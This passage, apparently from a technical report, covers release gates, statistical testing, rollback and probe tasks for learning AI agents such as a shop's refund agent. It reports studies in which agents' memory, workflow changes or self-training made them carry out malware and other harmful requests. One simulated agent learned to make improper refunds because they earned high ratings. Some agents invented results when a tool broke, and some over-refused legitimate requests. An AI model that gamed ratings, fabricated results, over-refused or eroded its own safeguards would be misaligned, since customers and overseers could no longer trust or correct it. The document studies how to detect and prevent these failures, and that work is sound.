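The model behind a shield can also be wrong, or become wrong as other agents learn. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2023) derives limits by formally verifying a simplified model of several agents, and adds a procedure that revises those limits when the environment changes. The paper tests it on three navigation problems. If the procedure runs automatically, the limits are no longer completely fixed, so someone should approve each revision and repeat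 the tests that a new version must pass before release.

Finally, a shield can act only on what its sensors detect. When the Nashville researchers judged their policy using the same roadside radar data it acts on, its warnings seemed correct 98.0% of the time. When they used more detailed camera data, the figure fell to 88.6%. An operator who checks a shield using only the shield's own inputs will miss the same kind of error.

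## Testing each new version before release

A shield stops only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. Everything else an agent learns reaches users with its next version, so the operator has to examine that version first. A *release gate* is the test that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. For the shop's customer service agent, it could have five steps:

1. *Offline evaluation.* Estimate from logged cases how well the new version would have done. No customer is at risk.
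2. *A fixed safety suite.* Run the version on test cases that stay the same from one release to the next, such as false claims and attempts to obtain another customer's address.
3. *A small live share.* Give the version to a random 5% of customers and compare them with customers who still get the old one.
4. *Full release.* Raise the share in stages to 100% and keep the alarms running.
5. *Return to an earlier version*, also called rollback, if the new one turns out to be harmful.

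The operator should fix the rules for each step before seeing any results. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate with fixed rules for an application made of several language-model agents. The rules turn five measures into a decision to promote, hold or roll back a version. In the paper's case study, a measure called evidence coverage helped most to identify severe regressions, meaning failures in things that used to work. The paper recommends watching response times and how the system routes its work, as well as the content of the answers.

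### Estimating performance from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how one policy would perform from cases that another policy handled. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use the *importance-weighted return*. For each logged case, this is

R × Π [π_new(action | situation) / π_old(action | situation)]

where R is the total reward in the case and Π means that the ratios for all its steps are multiplied together.

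Suppose the old version refunded broken glassware immediately in 80% of cases and asked for a photograph in 20%, and the new version would do the reverse. In 1,000 logged cases, immediate refunds earned 0.7 on average and photographs earned 0.4. Each refund case gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each photograph case a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate for the new version is

(800 × 0.25 × 0.7 + 200 × 4 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.46

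One photograph case counts as much as 16 refund cases, so the estimate depends mainly on 200 of the 1,000 cases. If the old version had never asked for a photograph, the logs could not show what happens when an agent asks for one.

Longer tasks make this worse, because a case's weight is the product of the weights for each action. If the new version is 1.5 times as likely to take each of ten logged actions, the case gets a weight of 58. If a language model's every token counts as an action, and each token in a 500-token answer became 2% more likely, the answer gets a weight of about 20,000. The operator can treat a whole decision, such as "refund", as one action, and run each version many times on the same case to see how often it makes that decision. This ignores the wording, which may also affect the customer's rating.

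An estimate alone isn't enough for a release decision, since it may be high by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute a lower bound on the new policy's performance, building on a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). The operator chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current version, and an acceptable error probability δ, such as 5%. The method uses a fifth of the logs to search for one promising candidate and the rest to compute a bound that the candidate's true performance exceeds with probability 1 − δ. The candidate passes if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise the method returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place.

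Separating the search data from the test data matters because a search through many policies will find some that look good on the search data by chance. Testing two candidates on the same data can double the probability of approving a bad one.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bound. The strictest adds no assumptions about how the estimates are distributed, but it needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement in one version of a standard test problem, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the logs, gave approximate guarantees with as few as 50 attempts. With δ at 5%, under 0.6% of approvals were wrong on the car problem, and none were wrong in a small grid world or an advertising problem based on a large company's data. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) later built similar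 bounds into an algorithm that deploys new models automatically.

These guarantees apply to one release at a time. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad release in *k* at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to *k*δ. At δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 releases, or about four days on Cursor's five-hour cycle. To keep it at 5% over a month of 144 releases, δ has to be about 0.035%. With the strict bound, the data needed grows roughly in proportion to ln(2/δ), so each release needs only a little over twice as much data as at δ = 5%.

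### When other agents make the logs wrong

The more serious problem is that off-policy evaluation assumes a stationary environment. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate when the environment changes, and note that advertisers often retrain every day for this reason. Other agents' learning can break the assumption completely, as happened when false claims multiplied while the shop's old records still favoured immediate refunds. Adding more old cases would make the shop more confident in the outdated value, because it narrows the confidence interval around it.

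An operator that runs all the agents could reweight the logs to account for every agent's change, provided it recorded the probability of each action. But the ratios multiply across agents. If ten agents each became 1.5 times as likely to take the action they took in a logged case, that case would get a weight of about 58, even if it lasted only one step. Fresh logs solve only part of the problem, because they can't include other agents' reactions to a version they haven't met.

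The shop can at least check whether old logs are still usable. It can use its March logs to estimate a range for what the version it ran in June should have earned, then compare that range with what the version actually earned. If the actual earnings are well outside the range, the March logs are too old to judge a new version.

### What a safety suite can prove

Suppose a version gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

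3 / n

The operator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a version fails less than once in 10,000 cases. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator then needs about 47,000 trials. A five-hour cycle produces 4.8 versions a day, which at 30,000 trials each requires about 144,000 trials a day. At an invented price of five cents per trial, that costs $7,200 a day.

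Even this standard isn't very demanding. Intercom's Fin resolves 2 million queries a week, so one failure in 10,000 would mean 200 failures a week. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 300 rewordings of each of 100 cases gives 30,000 trials, but they mostly measure performance on those 100 cases.

The operator can run far fewer trials by concentrating on dangerous cases. If only 1% of cases involve more than $500, and only those can go badly wrong, an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 1 in 100 among the large cases. About 300 trials on large cases can then show what would otherwise take 30,000. This no longer works if the agent learns to cause harm in the other 99%.

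A new version can score higher overall and still fail cases that the old version passed. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) tested a gate that compares versions case by case, counting the cases the new version fixes (they failed before and now pass) and the cases it breaks (they passed before and now fail). On a benchmark of tool use, one candidate fixed 42 cases and broke 28. Its total score was higher, but the gate rejected it because it had broken 4% of the cases that used to pass. The gate accepted the next candidate, which fixed 25 cases and broke three.

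On web browsing tasks, Zhang compared the full method with one that lacked this gate:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final score on unseen tasks | 34.2 | 35.0 |
| Regressions | 18 | 95 |
| Regression rate | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |

The gate lowered average performance by 0.8 points and avoided most regressions. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a release counts as bad when it has more regressions than a preset limit, and the gate itself restricts regressions. The method changes prompts, code and tools instead of model weights, and the experiments cover only single agents. An operator can use the same comparison for a policy that learns from outcomes, but has to allow for randomness. If an unchanged agent passes each case 95% of the time, it will fail about 5% of the cases it passed in the previous run. Each version should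 therefore attempt every case several times.

A test suite also becomes less reliable with reuse. After 144 releases in a month, the surviving version may be the one that happens to suit those test cases. Zhang kept a separate set of cases for a single final test. An operator that releases continually needs several such sets, so that it can introduce a new one periodically.

### Old and new versions in the same team

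A new version that passes its tests alone may fail when it runs with other agents. Suppose the shop's new sorting agent leaves fraud checks to the answering agent, while the new answering agent leaves them to the sorting agent. Each works well with the other's old version, but when the two new versions run together, neither checks for fraud.

If each of ten agents can run either an old or a new version, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Running 30,000 trials on each combination would take about 31 million trials in total. If each agent updates every five hours and the updates are evenly staggered, the combination in use also changes every 30 minutes.

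If the agents switch to their new versions one at a time in a fixed order, only ten new combinations need testing, and the operator can stop the sequence at any point. When the order can't be fixed, six well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair of agents in all four pairings of old and new versions. These six tests would expose the missing fraud check but could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular versions run together. Neither method covers a competitor's agents, which may change without notice.

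### Watching the live share without false alarms

Software companies call the small live release a *canary test*. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs canary tests as A/B tests between randomly chosen groups of users.

An ordinary statistical test is valid for one look at the data, at a time chosen in advance. Engineers want to look constantly so they can stop a bad release early, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Lindon and colleagues had seen Netflix developers check ordinary tests repeatedly. With ten evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. Frequent false alarms slow releases and lead people to ignore the test.

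A *sequential test* keeps its error rate however often anybody looks. Lindon and colleagues estimate, for each group, the share of observations at or below every possible value, and put a margin ε around the whole curve. For *n* observations and error rate α, the margins are

one look: ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

any number of looks: ε = 0.85 × √( (ln ln(en) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n )

where e ≈ 2.718. The test sounds an alarm once the gap between the two curves exceeds the two margins combined, each computed at half the overall error rate. With 10,000 observations and α = 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one look and 2.8 for any number. Twice the margin means about four times as much data for the same precision. In return, the operator can stop as soon as a large problem appears.

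In one Netflix test, the new software made videos slower to start, and the sequential test detected this after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped some videos from playing, and the test detected it after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that the previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. A version passes, and the test can end, when the largest plausible gap falls below a tolerance that the developer has set. It is also important to compare whole curves instead of averages, because a few very long delays can drive users away while barely changing the average.

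Those detection times depend on Netflix's high traffic. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 cases a day and puts 500 of them in each group. With α = 1%, detecting a fault that affects one case in ten takes about 3,600 cases per group, which the shop would need a week to collect. By then, a five-hour cycle would have produced 34 versions. Detecting a fault that affects one case in 200 would take about 1.5 million cases per group, or roughly eight years of traffic. For rare, serious failures, counting the failures themselves works better. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a sequential test for such counts that allows the event rate to vary over time.

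Learning agents outside the test cause two further errors. First, if the new version handles only a small share of cases, those agents may not have enough reason to react to it. Suppose a customer's claims agent gains 1 when a false claim succeeds and loses 0.2 when the shop refuses it, and only the shop's new version pays false claims. If the new version handles 5% of claims, a false claim earns an average of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.14, so the claims agents stay honest and the new version looks safe. At 20%, a false claim earns an average of 0.04, and at full release it earns 1. The operator therefore has to raise the share in stages and wait at each stage for the other agents to learn.

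Second, results may get worse in both groups. If the claims agents can't tell which version they will meet, they will send false claims to both once such claims become profitable. Comparing the groups then understates the damage, because it leaves out any harm common to both. The shop should also compare the old version's results during the test with its results before it. If it can, the shop should try the new version in one region first, so that agents elsewhere don't learn from it.

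### How small losses add up

An agent can get steadily worse even if every version passes its release test. Suppose the test allows each version to be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the last. If a new version is released every five hours, there are 144 releases in a 30-day month, and the agent could lose up to 14.4 points in total.

Each individual loss is very hard to detect. If the agent satisfies 90% of customers, a standard test that checks the results once, with a 5% false-alarm rate, needs about 1.1 million cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a drop of 2 points takes only about 3,000 cases per version. The operator could therefore easily detect the accumulated loss, but only by comparing the new version with one from several days earlier.

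Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, because each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before and still count as about as good. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same effect in software that diagnoses patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill people the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by 5 points or more and at least one improved.

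In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Two such updates in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower, although each model is acceptable compared with the one before. In the second, the proposals improved at first, then switched between improving and deteriorating every ten rounds. In the third, the proposals were worse on average but sometimes looked better, because the models' relative performance kept changing. The table gives the specificity of the last approved model, averaged over 50 runs; sensitivity was nearly the same.

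| Approval rule | Steady decline | Alternating quality | Changing ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original model | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.772 |
| Test against the last approved model | 0.719 | 0.801 | – |
| Test against the original model only | 0.778 | 0.749 | – |
| Test against every approved model | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.632 |

Testing against the last approved model lost nearly 7 points when the quality of proposals steadily declined. Testing against a fixed *reference version*, here the original model, prevented most of that loss. But it did badly when quality alternated, because once the approved model had improved, a much worse one could still beat the original. It approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, while the other two testing rules approved two or three.

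Testing against every approved model worked in both cases. Feng and colleagues' procedure starts with the oldest approved model and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in a 15-round window. The stricter tests approve good updates more slowly. When every proposal was a large improvement, average specificity over the whole period was 0.753, compared with 0.770 for testing against the last model. A related rule becomes more permissive each time a model proves clearly better than the previous benchmark.

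The last column is the most worrying for agents that learn alongside others. When the models' ranking kept changing, the careful rule ended 14 points below the original model, because evidence from one period was misleading in the next. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking is fairly constant before using their rules. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same point about earlier procedures and develops approval rules for data that shift over time.

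For the shop, this suggests accepting a new version only if it is at most 2 points worse than a fully tested reference version and also close to the best version since that reference. If each release lost 0.1 points, the first condition would stop the decline after about 20 releases instead of 144. The operator should run the reference and the new version side by side on today's cases, because the reference's old score was measured under different conditions. To keep the reference from getting worse over time, the operator should replace it only with a clearly better version.

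The shop can do this by keeping 1% of customers on the reference version. At 10,000 cases a day, that gives 3,000 cases a month, enough to detect a drop of about 2 points. This is too slow to stop a five-hour cycle after four days, so the gate still needs to run both versions on test cases before each release.

### Frequent small releases or rare large ones

With a fixed testing budget, each additional release leaves fewer trials for the others. The table shows a million trials divided over 30 days, assuming none fails.

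| Release | Versions in 30 days | Trials per version | Failure rate the test can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every five hours | 144 | 6,900 | above 1 in 2,300 |
| Every day | 30 | 33,000 | above 1 in 11,000 |
| About every week | 4 | 250,000 | above 1 in 83,000 |
| Once | 1 | 1,000,000 | above 1 in 330,000 |

Rare releases also leave time for delayed harm to appear and for other agents to adjust before the next change. But frequent releases make each change smaller, so problems are easier to trace and other agents have less to adjust to at once. Frequent releases also keep the training data fresh, which is the reason Jackson and colleagues give for Cursor's short cycle.

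The right interval between releases depends on how fast the operator learns about mistakes and how much harm they do. Cursor's users usually react to an edit within an hour, and they can undo it. The shop may not discover a false claim for weeks, so on a five-hour cycle it would release dozens of versions before anyone knew whether the first was good. The shop could keep training frequently and release only one thoroughly tested version a week, though its training data would then be somewhat older.

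Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical software, which is to approve updates automatically and have human experts do a comprehensive review every couple of years. An agent that changes several times a day needs that review far more often. Between reviews, the fixed reference limits how far the agent can drift.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the agent's own files, including its weights, memory, prompts, tool settings and reward code, if the operator has kept them all. If the operator restores only the weights, a bad note in memory will keep affecting decisions, and the old version will learn the same mistake again from a faulty reward.

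Returning to an old version can't take back money the agent has paid or messages it has sent, and it can't undo what other agents have learned. Suppose a new version of a shop's refund agent pays so many false claims that customers' agents raise the share of false claims from 10% to 60%. The shop then returns to the old version, which made most refunds immediately and passed every test when 10% of claims were false. Immediate refunds now lose money, so those test results no longer apply, and the old version may do worse than a newer one that asks for photographs.

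Learning should stay off for a while after a rollback, as the earlier example of three competing shops shows. After ten rounds, each shop's refund limit is about $62 too high. If one shop returns to $50 and keeps learning, its best response to the other two is 0.6 × (62 + 62) ≈ $74 above $50, so its next update raises its limit higher than it was before the rollback. If it stays frozen at $50, only the other two keep learning, and their errors fall to about $5 after five rounds. Freezing one agent won't always work, because with four shops, the other three would still push one another's limits up.

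In a team, the other agents may have changed since the restored version last ran, so this combination may also be untested. The operator should record which versions of the other agents were running at each release, and test the old version with the current ones before a rollback is needed. Results from the 1% of customers who still get the reference version help show how well it works with the current agents. If it has begun to fail, the operator needs a safer fallback, such as sending refund decisions to people until a repaired version passes the gate.

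## Measuring whether safety declines as experience accumulates

A release gate tests a finished version of an agent. An agent with experience memory can change after every case it handles by writing a note to memory, without a new release, so the operator has to keep measuring it between releases. Two studies measured agents as they gained experience, and both found that the agents became less careful.

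### Four routes to a less careful agent

Shao and colleagues separately studied changes in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the order in which a system calls its models and combines their answers. For memory and workflow, they gave coding agents the same 160 requests to write malicious software before and after the change.

| What changed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests carried out | Ordinary tasks solved |
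| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% | 46% → 60% |
| Memory (Qwen2.5-72B) | 46.3% → 11.9% | 53.1% → 75.0% | – |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% | 81.6% → 93.3% |

In the first row, the agent had worked through 50 software repair problems three times and kept a summary of the strategies that worked. It refused 159 of the 160 requests without these notes and 87 with them. In another 40 cases with the notes, it wrote code that the judge, a language model, did not count as a successful attack. An operator watching only the last column would have seen an improvement. The prompt with the notes also encouraged the agent to learn from them, so the 45-point fall in the refusal rate reflects the notes and the instruction together.

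The workflow experiment used an optimiser that searched for ways to solve more programming exercises. The winning workflow asks the model for three solutions and then selects one. It looks harmless, but Shao and colleagues found that the selection step can prefer a more detailed solution, which for a malware request may be the more harmful one. A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the system refuses only when all three attempts do, it refuses in

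0.363³ = 4.8%

of cases, which is close to the 5.6% observed. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck.

Shao and colleagues conclude that workflow changes did more damage than memory to the same model. Workflow changes did cause the larger relative fall in refusals, but memory caused a slightly larger fall in percentage points (34.4 against 30.7). The model's starting refusal rate also differed by ten points between the two experiments, although both used the same test. An operator who wants to compare results over time should keep everything else about the test fixed.

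The main experiment on weights used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and learns from solving them. Every model tested gave fewer safe answers afterwards. Safety, measured every 10 steps, declined gradually over 200 steps, although the researchers found nothing harmful in the training data. When the model instead learned by simply imitating its own correct solutions, 52.25% of its answers were safe, compared with 63.5% under reinforcement learning. A separate agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites after training itself.

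The tool experiments gave agents two similar tasks in a row. An agent might write a small program to unpack an archive, then reuse it on an archive containing a file path that escapes the intended folder. Across eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt public code containing hidden malicious instructions, and the best model refused only 7.3% of 371 samples. These results show that self-made and borrowed tools are risky, but not that safety declined, because there is no earlier score to compare them with.

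### One refund that set a habit

Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. Language models played the customers and rated the agent's responses, and the agent stored each case with its rating. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent with ten queries. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

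This is good evidence that a sudden change can happen, but not of how often it does. With ten queries, one different answer moves the score by ten points. Removing the record of that refund and repeating the queries would have tested the explanation more directly than reading the logs.

A larger experiment used hand-written histories in which the wrong action had the best record. It covered 40 cases, 10 each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a customer asks, "What is your exchange policy?" and the agent issues a refund. None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the histories. With the histories, in one of the three runs, the judge marked Gemini 2.5 Pro unsafe in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14.

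The rate of unsafe choices varied widely by field. In finance, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made none, while in customer service every model made at least eight out of ten. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training. In one medical case, Claude told a person with a gunshot wound to go to hospital, even though that advice had poor ratings, and wrote that safety came before satisfaction scores. A refund looks much less serious, so safety training may do little to prevent unsafe choices by an agent like the shop's.

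### Harmless experience

The coding agent's notes and the service agent's refund came from different kinds of experience, and the refund was itself a mistake. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience can reduce safety even when it comes only from harmless tasks in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They kept the models' weights fixed and used two kinds of memory. In the *offline* version, the agent received a fixed set of procedures drawn from 812 ordinary web tasks. In the *online* version, it added lessons to its memory as it worked. At each step, the agent retrieved the three most relevant entries.

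The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, 100 for web browsers from BrowserART and 269 for a simulated household robot from SafeAgentBench. A third benchmark had 657 web cases. With offline experience, GPT-4o carried out 50% of the BrowserART tasks, up from 37%. A difference of 13 tasks out of 100 would be weak evidence for one model alone. The stronger evidence is that the rate of unsafe behaviour rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks.

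Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so for the online version Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks carried out.

| Model | BrowserART: before / with experience / longer prompt | Household: before / with experience / longer prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 / 51 / 38 | 21.2 / 27.9 / 23.4 |
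| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 / 22 / 17 | 30.1 / 36.8 / 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 / 64 / 49 | 24.5 / 32.3 / 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 / 51 / 41 | 25.3 / 27.9 / 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 / 79 / 68 | 15.6 / 24.5 / 16.0 |

Length alone explains little of the rise, but the control wasn't entirely neutral. The added text included clarifications and constraints, which could have made the agents more careful. Irrelevant notes of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison.

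Zhao and colleagues think safety declines because an agent learns from records of completed tasks how to act, but never when to refrain. Their annotators read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 50% of these cases to general procedures for completing tasks and 45% to actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. In the other 5%, the agent had learned the right output format from experience.

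That last category reflects a gain in ability, because the agent had been "safe" before only because it couldn't produce a usable plan. This category accounted for 39% of Claude's cases in the household test, so part of the measured decline there is not a loss of caution. Operators should therefore count refusals separately from failed attempts.

Retrieving more entries made the agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless. In the household test, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries did worse than those that retrieved one or three. Most of the rise in unsafe behaviour came early, and no model returned to its starting level. In one run that continued for more than 800 steps, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to just over 55%. That increase is about 20 of the 657 test cases, so it is better evidence that the agent didn't recover than that it kept getting worse.

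### Stored refusals and over-refusal

An agent that learns to act from its successful tasks might also learn to refuse if its memory includes refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding 50 harmful tasks to the agents' ordinary work and controlling what went into memory. Unsafe behaviour kept rising when the memory held only cases where the agent had carried out the harmful task. It rose much less when the memory held refusals, or a mixture of the two, but the agents then completed fewer of their ordinary tasks because of *over-refusal*, which means turning down requests they should accept.

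Over-refusal can affect many more people than the harm it prevents, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of the shop's 10,000 daily cases are harmful, and that stored refusals raise the share of these the agent refuses from 60% to 90%. The agent then stops another 60 harmful cases a day. If the share of legitimate requests it refuses also rises from 1% to 5%, it turns away another 392 honest customers a day. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the 60 cases would have done.

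A note that records the reason for a refusal might lead to fewer unnecessary refusals later, because "Refused because the order belonged to another customer" applies to fewer cases than "refused a request for an address". The experiment compared refusals with completed tasks and didn't test different ways of writing a refusal, so the shop would have to test this itself.

### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each route. For memory, they told the agent that its notes were for reference only and that it must decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe solutions.

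| Repair | Measure | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes are for reference only | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes are for reference only | Unsafe choices, hand-written histories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Warning at the selection step | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Training on 1,000 safe examples | Safe answers, Absolute-Zero 7B | – | 59.5% | 62.75% |
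| Warning to check borrowed code | Malicious code refused, Qwen3-235B | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals (12.5 of 45 points for memory, 7.5 of 30.7 for the workflow). The memory instruction doesn't seem to hurt performance much, since the agent still solved 60% of its software problems. The warning about borrowed code worked much better, but nearly a third of the malicious samples still got through. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning new tools automatically and checking them again when the agent reuses them, though they didn't test this.

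Letting an agent correct its own memory can help more. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading notes among accurate ones and measured how often agents followed them. By the third round of questions, Qwen3-235B had been misled in 76.9% of cases. A safety instruction reduced this to 45.4%, and adding a memory-correction tool reduced it to 16.7%. In tasks that required using tools, however, the same combination only reduced the figure from 83.1% to 70.0%. With simulated users who praised risky shortcuts, it was still 81.7%. Because this was a stress test with planted errors, the results are better evidence about the repairs than about how often ordinary memories mislead an agent. The 81.7% figure is the most relevant to the shop, whose agent uses tools and learns from ratings.

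### Newer models and longer histories

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, provide independent support for the idea that accumulating memory can make agents less safe. They first showed why counting violations over time is misleading. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, covering the period when the energy company was approaching collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, partly because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

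The researchers saved copies of the agent's memory at regular intervals and tested the agent on the same questions with each copy, without letting it store anything new. They also ran each question with no memory. In two simulated offices, systems that searched their whole history eventually had memory-caused violations on 30% to 50% of questions, while a system that kept only recent material stayed at about 10% to 20%. These are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused trouble in a trial run. The rise mostly remained when they shuffled the past cases, which suggests that what the agent stores matters more than the order in which it arrives.

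A second experiment included more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in OpenClaw and a similar system. The researchers gave the agent a note describing a workflow that exposed passwords, and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes about unrelated work. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and system, though they rose least with Opus. GPT-5.4's violations reached two of 20 test tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six of 20 (30%) on the other system. No agent pointed out the problem. The researchers detected leaks by searching for unique fake passwords, so these results don't depend on a model's judgement.

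This result qualifies Zhao and colleagues' finding about length. A few short entries cause harm mainly through their content, but a large volume of harmless notes may also weaken an agent's attention to safety. The routine notes often mentioned settings and services, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of their volume from that of their subject.

Safety can therefore decline in newer models too, but all of this evidence comes from simulations or historical records, and most of it relies on model judges. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office tests, the judge's decisions matched people's about 91% of the time. The agents also worked alone. In the shop, customers' claims agents could learn to give five stars after an improper refund, which would make the well-rated mistake from round 60 happen regularly. Agents can also copy one another's bad habits, and preventing this requires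 separate controls.

### Probe tasks and when to run them

A *probe task* is a fixed test case that an operator gives to a copy of the agent to see how it behaves now. Nothing from the test may enter the agent's memory, reward or training data. The shop needs four kinds:

- requests the agent should refuse, such as false claims;
- legitimate requests that sound suspicious, such as a customer's third broken parcel in a month, to detect over-refusal;
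- questions where the wrong action tends to earn a good rating, like the one about the exchange policy;
- tasks with a broken tool, to see whether the agent admits that it failed. In Shao and colleagues' tests, memory made two models invent results in three more cases out of 30.

Each run should include the current agent, the same agent with an empty memory, and the reference version. If only the current agent does badly, the cause is probably its memory. If the agent with an empty memory also does worse than the reference version, the operator should check the weights, tools and workflow. If all three do worse than in earlier runs, the test or something outside the agent may have changed. The operator should also keep the same judge across runs, or rescore the old answers with the new one.

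Ten probes are too few, because an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass all ten in 35% of runs. Suppose instead that the shop uses 200 harmful requests and the reference version mishandles 5% of them, or about ten. An alarm set to sound at 17 failures would go off by chance in about 2.4% of runs and detect a rise to 10% about 80% of the time. As with release tests, the operator should compare the agent with the reference, not the previous run.

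The probes have to be timed to catch both early and late decline. Zhao and colleagues saw most of the rise early, so the shop could run the probes after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 stored cases. It has to keep running them after that, because the service agent in the other study was stable for 50 rounds before it changed. A nightly run would be a reasonable minimum for a shop with 10,000 cases a day. Even then, a bad habit that forms at a random time will affect an average of 5,000 cases before the next run, so the operator also needs extra runs after events likely to change the agent's behaviour.

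| Event | Reason for an extra run |
| --- | --- |
| An action that broke the rules receives a high rating | This preceded the sudden change in the service agent |
| The agent creates or imports a tool, or uses one for a new kind of task | A tool can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another |
| The workflow gains a step that selects or combines answers | Selection can filter out refusals |
| A scheduled process merges or summarises notes | In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' example, two people's severance payments became a promise to a third |
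| The agent starts retrieving more notes per task | More notes led to more unsafe behaviour |
| The operator changes the weights or the prompt | Earlier results may no longer apply |
| The rate of refunds or another monitored action moves | A habit may already have formed |

The extra run can be small if it targets the likely problem. After a well-rated improper refund, the shop could hold back the new note and run five refund probes with and without it. If the note changes the agent's behaviour in half of such cases, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five independent probes will show the change. This only works if something other than the rating, such as the order records, shows that the refund was improper.

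A monitor can also check the notes the agent retrieves before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations caused by memory in their two simulated offices. Judging by its published scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. That is too many if each alarm blocks a case, but acceptable if it only makes the agent answer again without its memory.

### When the curve falls

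An alarm should have consequences that the operator has decided in advance. For the shop, these could be:

1. *Stop learning at once.* Turn off updates and new notes, and send the affected decisions, such as immediate refunds, to people. If the alarm turns out to be false, little is lost.

2. *Repeat the test.* Run every probe several times and add some that the operator has kept in reserve. This shows whether the fall was chance and whether it extends beyond the usual questions.

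3. *Find the part responsible.* Give the agent the reference version's weights, memory, tools and workflow, one at a time. If restoring the old memory brings the refusals back, the problem is in the notes. If no single change does, two parts may be causing it together.

4. *Find the note, if there is one.* After a sudden fall, the operator can remove half of the recent notes, run the probes, and continue with whichever half causes the problem. With 1,000 new notes and one culprit, this takes about ten runs. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, train a model to identify such notes before the agent acts. After a gradual fall there may be no single culprit, and the operator should retrieve fewer notes or restore an older store.

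5. *Set a standard for starting again.* The agent should return to the reference version's level on harmful requests without refusing more legitimate ones. An improvement alone isn't enough, since the repairs above often left most of the decline in place.

Restoring an older memory is more dependable than adding a warning, but it also removes useful lessons. The coding agent's notes had raised its success rate from 46% to 60%, and deleting them all would lose that gain. Saving a copy of the memory after every successful probe run limits the loss to what the agent has learned since the last copy.

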